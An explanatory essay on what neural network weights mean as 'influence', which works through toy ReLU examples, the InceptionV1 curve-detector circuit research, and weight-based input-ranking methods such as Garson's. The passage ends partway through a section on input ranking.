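# Reading a neural network's weights as the influence of one neuron on the next

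## What a weight is and what "influence" can mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into another, such as scores for what the photograph might show. It computes the output using many small connected units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each connection between neurons has a number called a weight, and most of what the network can do depends on these weights. Training sets them automatically, usually by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the network's errors. A large modern network has billions of weights.

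The "influence" of one neuron on the next can mean at least five different quantities, and the weight between them is only one. Much of the difficulty in interpreting weights comes from this ambiguity. Textbooks commonly describe a weight as the strength of one neuron's influence on a neuron that follows it. A positive weight excites the next neuron, a negative weight inhibits it, and a larger weight has a stronger effect. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, have had success with image models by looking for large weights, but in other networks large weights can have very little effect.

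### The arithmetic of one neuron

Each neuron outputs a single number, its activation, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. To get a neuron's activation, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and adds one further number that belongs to the neuron itself, the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation. A nonlinear function, the activation function, then converts the pre-activation into the activation:

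> z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b
>
> a = f(z)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the earlier neurons, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is the bias, z is the pre-activation and f is the activation function. The nonlinear step is essential because any stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

A very common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is on when its pre-activation z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and is otherwise off and outputs zero.

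EPFL's course page *Multilayer perceptrons* writes out a complete small network in this way. The network has one input, four middle neurons and one output neuron. Each middle neuron has one weight and one bias, and the output neuron has four weights and one bias, for a total of eight weights and five biases. Much larger networks use the same arithmetic.

### How "strength of influence" became the usual phrase

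The vocabulary comes from biology. A nerve cell passes signals to other nerve cells at junctions called synapses. Signals at some synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and signals at others make it less likely. Miikkulainen (2011) gives "synaptic efficacy" as a synonym for weight in *Weight*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning, but calls the resemblance loose.

A famous early mathematical model of the neuron had no weights in the modern sense. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, assumed that a neuron either fires or stays silent, and that it fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses, its threshold, are active at about the same time. One cell could have several synapses on another, so a stronger connection was one with more synapses. A single active inhibitory synapse "absolutely prevents excitation"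 at that moment, whereas a negative weight in a present-day network only subtracts from the total input and can be outweighed by enough positive input. McCulloch and Pitts also considered a milder form of inhibition, in which each inhibitory signal raises the neuron's threshold by one, and proved that it makes no difference to what such nets can compute, although the timing may change.

Their theory also assumed that the structure of a net stays fixed. Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, instead proposed connections that strengthen with use. If cell A repeatedly helps to fire cell B, some growth or metabolic change raises "A's efficiency, as one of the cells firing B". Hebb thought the most likely mechanism was the growth of small knobs that widen the contact between the cells. Three fibres with large knobs might then fire a cell that would otherwise need four. In his account,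 a cell usually needs input from at least two others to fire, so A's efficiency is a share in a joint effect, a qualification that later summaries tend to omit.

Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) came closer to today's arithmetic. It describes a model of a learning machine whose units add up excitatory and inhibitory impulses and fire when the sum reaches a threshold. But the 1958 version learns a "value" for each sending unit, and a unit with a high value sends more effective impulses along all its connections. It does not yet learn a separate number for each pair of units, which could be large for one receiver and small for another.

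By the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, represented the connection from one unit to another with a single signed number. The sign showed whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and the size showed its strength. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes connectionist networks in these terms, and teaching material on machine learning still uses them. In the Stanford course notes *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, for example, weights "control the strength of influence" of one neuron on another.

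The ambiguity is clearest in *Learning by Training Neural Nets*, a chapter of Patrick Winston's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1992). There, a weight "determines the nature and strength of one node's influence on another", but the next sentence defines that influence as the sending neuron's output multiplied by the weight. The weight determines the influence in the first sentence but is only one of two factors in the second. The difference hardly matters in the chapter's opening examples, where neurons output either 0 or 1, because the product equals the weight whenever the sending neuron fires and is zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron can output any non-negative number, so the product can differ from the weight by any factor.

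The same chapter has a toy network in which a person can read every weight. It classifies two people from a group of six as siblings or acquaintances. The six form two families of three. One middle neuron fires if the pair includes anyone from the first family, and another does the same for the second family. Both send their output to an "acquaintances" neuron and a "siblings" neuron. The acquaintances neuron has two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both families are present. The siblings neuron has two weights of −1 and a threshold of −1.5, so it fires when only one family is present, because the sum is then −1, whereas two families bring it to −2, below the threshold.

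Every weight into the siblings neuron is inhibitory, but the neuron still fires for every pair of siblings. Its threshold acts as a bias of +1.5, so the neuron is on by default and the weights can only switch it off. Someone who looked at the weights and ignored the biases would conclude that the neuron could never fire. Even with the biases included, this reading depends on a network built for the purpose. In general, according to the chapter, the ability to recognise things is spread over many more neurons and weights, and the role of any particular one "becomes obscure".

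### The part that is exactly true

The informal reading is always true in one sense. A weight is the change in the next neuron's pre-activation per unit change in the earlier neuron's activation, with the other inputs held fixed. If a₁ rises by one unit, the next neuron's pre-activation changes by exactly w₁. This rate is the same for any size of change, for any values of the other inputs, and whether the next neuron is on or off.

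The biological comparison also supports this. Miikkulainen describes synaptic efficacy as determining how much each incoming spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's membrane potential, the voltage that has to build up before the cell fires. The membrane potential corresponds to the pre-activation. Synaptic efficacy does not by itself determine whether the cell fires.

A weight is exactly the amount that each unit of the earlier neuron's activation adds to the later neuron's pre-activation, which may not change the later neuron's output. Because a weight is a rate per unit of activation, comparing two weights makes sense only if the two earlier neurons have activations on similar scales. A designer can often change those scales, and the weights with them, without changing what the network does.

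Whether a positive weight excites the next neuron depends on the earlier neuron's activation function. ReLU activations are never negative, so a positive weight from a ReLU neuron either adds something to the next pre-activation or adds nothing, and "excites" is a fair description. Some other activation functions can output negative numbers. A positive weight multiplied by a negative activation lowers the next pre-activation, so the same connection can excite on one input and inhibit on another. With either kind of activation function, a rise in the earlier activation always raises the next pre-activation if the weight is positive. If the next neuron uses ReLU, its output then either rises or stays the same.

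### One neuron, several answers

Suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs, X and Y. The weight from X is 2, the weight from Y is −0.5, and the bias is 1. For some photograph or sentence, X has an activation of 0.1 and Y has one of 10. Which input has more influence?

Going by the weight, X does. Its weight is four times the size of Y's.

The answer changes if influence means contribution, which is the weight times the earlier neuron's activation. This is the amount the earlier neuron adds to the pre-activation on one particular input, and it matches the more specific definition in Winston's chapter. X contributes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and Y contributes −0.5 × 10 = −5, which is 25 times as much in the opposite direction. With the bias, the pre-activation is 0.2 − 5 + 1 = −3.8, so the neuron outputs zero.

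Influence can also mean the local slope, which is how much the output changes for a very small change in an earlier activation. For one neuron, it equals the weight times the slope of the activation function at the current pre-activation. The slope of ReLU is 1 when the pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative. Here the pre-activation is −3.8, so both local slopes are 0, and neither X nor Y has any influence by this measure. X would have to rise from 0.1 to above 2 before the output changed.

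Other activation functions shrink the effect instead of cutting it off. The S-shaped function in Winston's chapter, which was standard before ReLU, has a slope of at most 0.25, and the slope approaches zero when the pre-activation is very positive or very negative. If an input has a weight of 2, the local slope from that input to the neuron's output is therefore at most 0.5.

An experimenter could also delete a connection, usually by setting its weight to zero, and record what changes, which is called the ablation effect. Without Y, the pre-activation is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, and the output rises from 0 to 1.2. Without X, the pre-activation is −4 and the output stays at zero. So Y has a substantial ablation effect even though its local slope is zero. A tiny nudge leaves the pre-activation far below zero, whereas deleting Y raises it by 5, from −3.8 to 1.2, which switches the neuron on.

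Ablation is awkward too, because the effect of removing one input depends on which others are still there. In the same neuron, deleting X doesn't change the output while Y is in place, but once Y is gone, deleting X lowers the output from 1.2 to 1.

If Y's activation falls from 10 to 1 while the weights and bias stay the same, the pre-activation becomes 0.2 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.7. Because this is positive, the neuron outputs 0.7.

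| Quantity | X, when Y is 10 | Y, when Y is 10 | X, when Y is 1 | Y, when Y is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weight | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Contribution | 0.2 | −5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Local slope | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Change in output after removal | 0 | +1.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

When Y is 1, each local slope equals the corresponding weight, and removing an input subtracts exactly its contribution from the output. This is because the neuron is on and stays on after every removal, so ReLU has no effect. The neuron turns off when Y reaches 2.4, where the pre-activation is zero. Even when Y is 1, the quantities rank the inputs differently. X has the larger weight and slope, while Y has the larger contribution and ablation effect.

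### Importance to the loss

All of these numbers measure influence only as far as the neuron's own output, but people who ask which weights matter often want to know how much the network's performance depends on them. Performance is usually measured by the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

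This question can't be answered from the two-input neuron alone. An output of 1.2 instead of 0 might make a prediction worse or better, or make no difference if the neuron's outgoing weights are close to zero. The answer depends on everything downstream and on the choice of data, since the loss is normally an average over many inputs. A connection that is vital for one rare kind of sentence can have little effect on that average.

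One can measure importance by deleting a weight and recording how far the loss rises. Training relies on something cheaper, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Winston's chapter derives it as a product of three factors:

- the activation of the sending neuron
- the slope of the activation function at the receiving neuron
- the benefit to the network of a change in the receiving neuron's output

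A weight's value affects the slope of the loss with respect to that weight only indirectly, by helping to set the pre-activation. A connection with a weight of zero can still have a steep slope and get a large correction in the next training step.

In the example with Y at 1, a small change to Y's weight affects the loss ten times as much as an equal change to X's weight, although Y's weight is smaller. X and Y feed the same neuron, so this difference comes only from their activations. With Y at 10, the neuron is off and the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is zero. That input therefore contributes nothing to the training update for either weight, even if deleting Y's weight would change the prediction.

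### From one neuron to many layers

An early neuron usually reaches a late one through several layers of neurons in between, and along many routes at once. The chain rule of calculus gives its local effect. For each path from the early neuron to the late one, multiply together all the weights on the path and the slope of the activation function at every neuron after the start. Then add up the products for all the paths:

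> local effect = sum over all paths of (weight × slope) × (weight × slope) × …

*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) uses this sum, with one more factor at the end of each path for the output neuron's effect on the loss.

In a ReLU network, a neuron's slope is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) defines a path as active when every neuron along it is on. An active path contributes the product of its weights. If any neuron on the path is off, the product is "zeroed out" (*The Shattered Gradients Problem*, 2017), however large the weights are.

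Suppose neuron S feeds two neurons, P with a weight of 3 and Q with a weight of 2. Both feed neuron T, P with a weight of 1 and Q with a weight of −2. The path through P has a product of 3 and the path through Q has a product of −4. If T is on, the local effect of S on T is:

- −1 when P and Q are both on
- 3 when only P is on
- −4 when only Q is on
- 0 when both are off

S has only positive outgoing weights, but it can excite or inhibit T, depending on the input. Even if we know every weight, we can't tell which it does unless we also know which neurons are on.

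The number of paths grows very fast. By the counting in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, a network of ten layers with a hundred neurons each has 10²⁰ paths from the first layer to the last. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing these slopes, gets the same total without listing the paths. It works backwards from the output one layer at a time. To get the result for a neuron, it multiplies weight, slope and the result already computed for each neuron in the next layer, then adds up these products.

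The product of the weights along one path is also a poor guide to the products along other paths, at least before training. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* models a network whose weights are independent random numbers with mean zero. In this model, the products along any two different paths are uncorrelated, even when the paths share most of their connections. Training changes this because it adjusts the weights together.

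Because the rule multiplies, a single zero anywhere on a path removes that path from the sum. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* shows that, in a network without biases, a group of neurons stays cut off during training if all its connections to and from the rest of the network have a weight of zero. No signal enters the group and no path leads out of it, so the slope of the loss with respect to those connections is also zero. This holds however large the weights inside the group are.

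The sum over paths is a local slope, so it holds only for the current input and for changes too small to switch any neuron on or off. In the small EPFL network, for example, four paths lead from the input to the output. If the four middle neurons use ReLU and the output neuron passes on its pre-activation unchanged, the graph of output against input is made of straight pieces with at most four bends, one where each middle neuron switches on or off. The slope of each piece is the sum over the paths active there. The slope changes at each bend because a different set of paths becomes active, even though the network's eight weights stay the same.

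## Reading how an image model detects curves

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It scores a photograph on each of about a thousand categories. Some of its neurons detect curves, though nobody designed them to, and in 2020 and 2021 a group based mainly at OpenAI studied the weights to work out how. They read each weight in the usual way, as the strength of one neuron's influence on the next. This worked so well for curves that one of them could build a similar detector by hand.

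### Weights with positions

In the small networks described so far, each pair of connected neurons has one weight. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image. In effect, it has a copy of each curve detector at every position, so it can detect a curve anywhere in a photograph. The copies' activations form a grid called a channel. Researchers usually count all the copies as one neuron.

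The connection between two such neurons is a small grid of weights, because the position of the earlier neuron's activity matters. The curve detectors have grids of 5 × 5, or 25 weights for each earlier neuron. The middle weight applies to the copy of the earlier neuron at the same position as the later one. The top-left weight applies to the copy two steps up and two steps to the left. To get the later neuron's pre-activation at position (x, y), the network adds up all these contributions:

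> z(x, y) = b + sum over earlier neurons c and offsets i, j of w_c(i, j) × a_c(x + i, y + j)

Here i and j each run from −2 to 2. This is the same arithmetic as before, with a separate weight for each position. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so a positive weight can only excite and a negative weight can only inhibit.

### The curve circuit

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons, in a layer named mixed3b, that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. One might fire for an arch, like the top of a circle, another for an arch tilted to one side, and another for an upside-down arch, like the bottom of a circle.

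These neurons get most of their input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the layer before, mixed3a. Take an early detector and a later one that both prefer arches. In the grid of weights between them, the strong positive weights are themselves in the shape of an arch, with small negative or zero weights around them. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the top two of the five rows might look like this, with only zeros in the three rows below:

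```
 0     1     1     1     0
 1   -0.2  -0.2  -0.2    1
```

The short pieces of a long arch all curve in roughly the same way, so the arch activates the early detector at many points along its length. If the early detector has an activation of 1 at the five positions with positive weights, it contributes 5 to the later neuron. If the same arch is one row lower in the image, the early detector fires at three positions with a weight of −0.2 each and two with a weight of 0, so it contributes −0.6. The copy of the later neuron one row down receives the contribution of 5 instead.

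The grid from an early detector with the opposite orientation is roughly the reverse, with negative weights at every point along the arch. These negative weights probably help correct an error in the early detectors, which also respond weakly to curves that are upside down from the ones they prefer. Positive weights alone would pass this error on. But an upside-down arch activates the upside-down detectors much more strongly, so their negative weights can outweigh the error. The detectors in mixed3b no longer respond to upside-down curves.

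If the early detector is tilted slightly compared with the later one, the positive weights are often stronger towards the end of the curve where the two line up better. The weights into a detector for tilted arches look like the weights into the arch detector, rotated by the same angle. Olah and colleagues call this an "equivariant circuit". It greatly reduces the work of understanding the ten detectors, since someone who understands one mostly understands the others.

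### Do the neurons really detect curves?

This explanation depends on the labels. If the early neurons respond to something other than curves, a curve-shaped pattern of weights means something else too. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the labels are right. Four of them don't use the weights between neurons at all, so they can support the labels without circularity:

- Starting from random noise, the researchers adjusted an image to make a detector fire as strongly as possible. This reliably produced curves.
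- The photographs that made a detector fire most strongly contained curves in the expected orientation.
- Computer-drawn curves made each detector fire only near its preferred orientation. Straight lines and sharp corners did not make it fire strongly.
- When the researchers rotated a photograph that set off one detector, that detector gradually stopped firing and the next one in the family started.

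The drawn curves are probably the best evidence, because the researchers could vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The detectors were also fragile, and a barely visible change in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations.

Weak activations are harder to interpret. One researcher labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the detector's activations. Strong activations matched clear curves, but they are rare. Images with a curve or an imperfect curve made up about 55% of the detector's total activity. Some of the other images, though probably not all, contained subtle curves that the labeller had missed. The seven arguments do not rule out a second kind of image that activates the detectors, as long as it is rare or has a weak effect.

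The remaining three arguments use the weights. The first is that the circuit itself implements a sensible method for detecting curves. The second is that neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors as one would expect. These neurons respond to circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces, and they do so by, for example, combining detectors for different orientations around a circle. This evidence is useful but not fully independent, because it also relies on labels for the later neurons.

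A more direct check is to change the network and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Olah gave an example in a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, from a different part of InceptionV1, where separate groups of neurons handle left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Deleting a detector for a right-facing head and neck made the model misclassify animals facing right.

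### Building the detectors by hand

The last and most ambitious of the seven arguments is that researchers who understand the curve circuit should be able to write one themselves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a blank network by hand, without training it on any images. The person who chose the weights did so without looking at the ones InceptionV1 had learned.

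The hand-built network has hundreds of neurons over five layers and about 50,000 parameters. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the parameters from a few rules. The first stage consists of Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle. These feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors. Those then feed the full curve detectors. At each stage the program follows much the same rule, putting positive weights along the shape to be detected and repeating the pattern at every orientation.

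The researchers then showed drawn curves to both networks and compared the responses over a range of radii and orientations. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-built neurons "approximate the natural ones". Olah and colleagues had described the imitation as significant but not exact. The clearest known difference is that the learned detectors keep working when the colour or texture of a curve changes, while the hand-built ones are much less reliable. The simple account of lines and curves doesn't explain InceptionV1's robustness to these changes. The trained network also has early neurons that deal with colour and texture, and the curve detectors draw on some of them.

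Opinions differ on how much the hand-built circuit proves. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience might offer AI safety, says it reproduces the main findings from the trained circuit. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical paper on explainable AI, goes further and treats the close resemblance between the two circuits as evidence that the researchers' account "accurately reflects the mechanistic organization" of the trained one.

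The first description is safer. The hand-built network shows that the proposed method is enough to detect drawn curves. This is a serious test, because a vague or mistaken account would probably have produced a network that didn't work. But the test can't show that InceptionV1 uses only this method. The trained detectors could use the same large weights plus thousands of small ones that matter for photographs and make little difference to clean drawings. The problem with colours and textures suggests that something like this is true.

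Still, someone looked at the large weights, described an algorithm in a few sentences, and wrote a program that reproduced much of the behaviour. This would be hard to explain if those weights were meaningless.

### Curves in other networks

Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in three other convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They called this evidence anecdotal, and finding similar neurons is weaker evidence than finding the same pattern of weights between them.

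The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave some orientations poorly covered. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to look for detectors of those orientations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of new units, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of the new units turned out to be curve detectors for the missing orientations. No single neuron corresponds to them, so nobody could have found them by going through the neurons one by one, and the neuron-to-neuron grids don't show their connections.

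Curve detectors also appear in vision transformers, a newer type of image model that divides an image into patches and passes information between them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a set of detectors in the second layer of one such model that together cover all angles. The paper also uses sparse autoencoders to find them, because individual neurons in vision transformers are harder to interpret. To connect units in different layers, it uses local slopes and activations to estimate how much each unit affected the output on a given image, rather than reading the weights between units. Curve detection therefore seems to be common, but whether it can be read directly from neurons and weights may depend on the kind of network.

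### A weight between two unknown neurons

The curve circuit took months of work, and most of InceptionV1 is harder to analyze. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) discuss three obstacles that may explain why researchers rarely look at weights beyond the first layer.

One difficulty in reading weights is a lack of context. In the first layer, each weight connects to the red, green or blue value of a pixel, so a person can view the weights as a small picture. Deeper in the network, a weight of 0.8 between neuron 89 and neuron 110 can't be interpreted without knowing what both neurons respond to. Voss and colleagues compare the weights to the machine instructions in a compiled program. To understand such a program, a person has to work out what each stored value represents and name it. The researchers often label a neuron with the image that makes it fire most strongly.

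Interpreting a weight requires understanding the neurons at both ends, so the share of weights that can be interpreted is smaller than the share of neurons that are understood. Olah said in a 2020 talk that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. If those neurons were spread evenly through the network, about 9% of connections would have a well-understood neuron at both ends. In the early layers, where the group understood about 80% of neurons, the same calculation gives 64%. This is one reason the curve circuit, which is in those layers, was a good place to start.

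Some neurons also have no single label because they respond to several different things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight covers all 25 combinations, so it can't be set separately for each. InceptionV1 detects cars cleanly at one layer, but in the next layer cars share neurons with dogs.

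### Multiplying weights across layers

The second obstacle is that important interactions are often indirect. Two neurons may be several layers apart, with no weight between them. Researchers can summarise the connection by multiplying the weight matrices that link the layers. Voss and colleagues call the result an expanded weight, and later researchers usually call it a virtual weight.

In practice, expanded weights are computed by replacing every nonlinear step with the closest linear one and then taking the slope from the earlier neuron to the later one. For ReLU, this amounts to the sum-over-paths rule with every slope set to 1, as if all the neurons in between were on. The result is convenient because it no longer depends on the input image, but this is also its main weakness.

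InceptionV1 saves computation by squeezing many channels into a few before it applies a 5 × 5 grid of weights. The neurons in this bottleneck tend to be polysemantic because they carry so much information, so *Zoom In* skips them. Its curve-shaped grids are expanded weights, the product of the weights into the bottleneck and the weights out of it. This product ignores the ReLU between them. The hand-built detectors worked, which suggests that ignoring the ReLU did little harm for curves, or at least didn't hide the main pattern.

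Expanded weights can also show what the direct weights obscure. Neuron 208 in mixed3b responds to image regions with a black-and-white centre. Its strongest inputs are five neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. These hint at what it detects, but the expanded weights from one layer further back show more simply that it responds to the absence of colour in the centre.

### A boundary detector with weights that cancel

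Ignoring ReLU causes trouble for neuron 345 in mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries between objects. One of the clues it uses is a change in texture. In a photograph of a hummingbird, for instance, the feathers may be finely detailed while the background is blurred. Fine detail has a high spatial frequency, because brightness changes over short distances, and a blur has a low one.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to changes between fine detail and blur. One might fire when there is fine detail on the left and blur on the right. Its weights from the previous layer, conv2d2, are easy to read. Neurons that respond to fine detail excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, and neurons that respond to smooth areas do the opposite. Another neuron has the mirror image of this pattern.

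For a boundary, it usually doesn't matter which side is blurred. The boundary detector therefore has strong positive weights from both kinds of neuron, along a vertical line. Other boundary detectors work similarly. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from the high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries.

So each step is readable by itself. But suppose we skip the middle layer and ask how fine detail in conv2d2 affects the boundary detector. A toy version shows what goes wrong. Let L be the amount of fine detail on the left and R the amount on the right. Let all the weights be 1 or −1, with no biases:

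> first detector = max(0, L − R)
>
> second detector = max(0, R − L)
>
> boundary detector = first detector + second detector

Two paths lead from L to the boundary detector. The weights along the path through the first detector multiply to 1 × 1 = 1, and those along the path through the second multiply to −1 × 1 = −1. The expanded weight is the sum of these products, which is zero. The expanded weight from R is also zero. Someone who looked only at the expanded weights would conclude that fine detail has no influence on the boundary detector.

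If an image has L = 5 and R = 2, the first detector outputs 3, the second is off, and the boundary detector outputs 3. A little more detail on the left raises the output by the same amount, so detail on the left excites the boundary detector. If L = 2 and R = 5, the output is again 3, but the first detector is off and the second is on. More detail on the left now lowers the output, so it inhibits the boundary detector. If both sides have the same amount of detail, the output is zero.

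In the toy version, the two middle neurons are never on at the same time, but the expanded weight is calculated as if both always were. No set of linear weights could do this job. A linear rule that gave 0 for a blank image and 5 for detail of 5 on either side alone would give 10 for detail of 5 on both sides, where there is no boundary.

The same thing happens in InceptionV1, though the real circuit has more inputs. Voss and colleagues show it for neuron 89 in conv2d2, a fine-detail neuron. Its weights to the high-low frequency detectors are strong, but its expanded weights to the boundary detector are close to zero. An expanded weight near zero can therefore mean either that two neurons are unrelated or that one strongly excites the other in some images and strongly inhibits it in others.

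*High-Low Frequency Detectors* gets around this by keeping positive and negative influences separate when it combines layers, which in the toy version would give +1 and −1 instead of a single zero. The paper still warns that removing the nonlinear steps is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior". It claims only that the result gives some idea of what would happen if the neurons in between did fire. Voss and colleagues also suggest finding the largest slope that one neuron can have on another, taking the slope for one particular image, or collecting slopes over many images and sorting them into typical cases. The last two require running the network on real inputs, so they don't rely on the weights alone.

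### Too many small weights

The third obstacle is the number of weights. The layer before the curve detectors has 256 neurons, and a curve detector has a 5 × 5 grid of expanded weights for each one, or 6,400 in total. Looking at all of them is tedious, so people usually start with the largest and stop when the rest seem too small to matter. This leaves many small weights unexamined.

The small weights in the tail can add up. Suppose a neuron has ten weights of 1 and a thousand weights of 0.02, and every earlier activation is 1. The large weights contribute 10 in total, and the small ones contribute 20. If the small weights have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and their total will usually be between -1 and 1. Their combined effect therefore depends not only on their size but also on their signs and on which earlier neurons tend to be active together.

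Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing for the curve detectors, but acknowledged many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. Voss and colleagues likewise didn't know how much the small weights mattered in the network as a whole, and thought polysemantic neurons were a reason to suspect that these weights contained something important.

One alternative is to look for patterns across many weights instead of picking out the largest. Factorisation approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few patterns in different proportions. Applied to the high-low frequency detectors, it finds one pattern for fine detail and one for smooth areas, which together account for much of how the detectors work. The same two patterns appear in several other networks. But factorisation can also merge neurons that should stay separate. For a boundary detector, a basic version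 puts neurons for detail on the left and neurons for detail on the right into one pattern. Each pattern also mixes neurons that have their own ReLUs, so it is harder to follow through the next nonlinear step than a single neuron.

Another option is to remove the small weights. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) automates the search for circuits like those in InceptionV1 by cutting a network down to the connections that a chosen feature needs. It also measures how well the feature is preserved at each level of pruning, so researchers can test how much the small weights matter instead of judging by eye.

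## Ranking a network's inputs by their weights

A weight deep inside an image model is hard to interpret until someone works out what both of its neurons respond to. Scientists who train small networks on measurements start with half of this information, because each input is a named quantity. An ecologist might use a stream's temperature, depth and flow to predict how many fish live in it, and then want to know which of the three matters most.

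Ecologists and other applied scientists have tried to rank a network's inputs by multiplying and adding the weights between each input and the output. These sums can misrepresent what the network computes. Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings often use a linear model, which has one weight per input and no middle neurons. Its weights describe its computation exactly, but they can still lead researchers to the wrong part of the brain.

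### Garson's shares

The ecologists' networks usually have one layer of middle neurons and one output neuron, so each input has one path to the output through each middle neuron. A method that Garson published in 1991 divides each middle neuron among the inputs:

1. For each path, multiply the weight into the middle neuron by the weight out of it, and drop any minus sign.
2. At each middle neuron, divide each input's product by the total for all inputs. This is the input's share of that neuron.
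3. Add up each input's shares over all the middle neurons, then rescale the results so that they total 100%.

*Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021), which forecasts radon levels in an underground laboratory, writes the first two steps and the adding up as one formula:

> c_i = sum over middle neurons j of |w_ij × v_j| / (sum over inputs k of |w_kj × v_j|)

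Here w_ij is the weight from input i to middle neuron j, and v_j is the weight from that neuron to the output.

Beck (2024), in *Package 'NeuralNetTools'*, the manual for a software package that implements the method, includes a small example network. Call its inputs A and B and its middle neurons H1 and H2:

| Middle neuron | Weight from A | Weight from B | Bias | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
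| H1 | 1.49 | 0.16 | 13.12 | −0.52 |
| H2 | −0.19 | −0.16 | −0.11 | 0.81 |

A gets 90% of H1 and 54% of H2, and B gets the rest. After rescaling, A's importance is 72% and B's is 28%.

The output weight v_j appears in both the top and the bottom of the formula's fraction, so it cancels. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* therefore leaves out the output weights. A middle neuron with almost no connection to the output then counts as much as any other. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* avoids this problem by multiplying each share by the size of v_j. Both versions go by Garson's name. On Beck's example the second version gives 68% and 32%, which is close to the first version's result, but the gap can be much larger.

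### Keeping the signs

Garson's method drops the minus signs, so it can't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. It also adds together opposing effects that should partly cancel. Kingston, Maier and Lambert (2003), in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, describe an input that raises the output through one middle neuron and lowers it through another.

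The connection-weight method, which Julian Olden and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, keeps the signs and skips the shares:

> c_i = sum over middle neurons j of w_ij × v_j

In Beck's example, A gets 1.49 × (−0.52) + (−0.19) × 0.81 = −0.93, and B gets −0.21. By these numbers, both inputs lower the output, and A's effect is more than four times as strong as B's.

This is the sum-over-paths rule with every slope set to 1, as in the expanded weights that researchers calculated for InceptionV1. If the middle neurons are linear, the slopes really are 1 and the result is exact. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* makes this point for a network with two linear layers, where the combined coefficients directly give each input's contribution.

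With nonlinear neurons, the biases matter too. H1 has a bias of 13.12. If the middle neurons use the S-shaped function and the inputs stay between −1 and 1, H1's pre-activation is always above 11, so its output is practically 1 whatever the inputs are. Its slope is about two millionths when both inputs are zero. Most of A's score comes from the path through H1, even though H1 barely responds to A.

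Only H2 responds noticeably, and its weights from A and B are similar. If the output neuron passes on its pre-activation unchanged, the output's local slopes with both inputs at zero are −0.038 for A and −0.032 for B. A therefore matters about a fifth more than B, but the ratio is above four by the connection-weight method and above two by both versions of Garson's method. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) points out that the connection-weight method leaves out every bias and activation function. Garson's method also leaves them out.

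### Two networks that differ in one bias

An even simpler network makes the signed sum fail completely. It has one input, x, and two ReLU neurons in the middle:

> f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 2)

The weights from x to the two hidden neurons are both 2, and the weights from those neurons to the output are 1 and −1. The output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the signed sum is 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0, which wrongly suggests that x has no influence.

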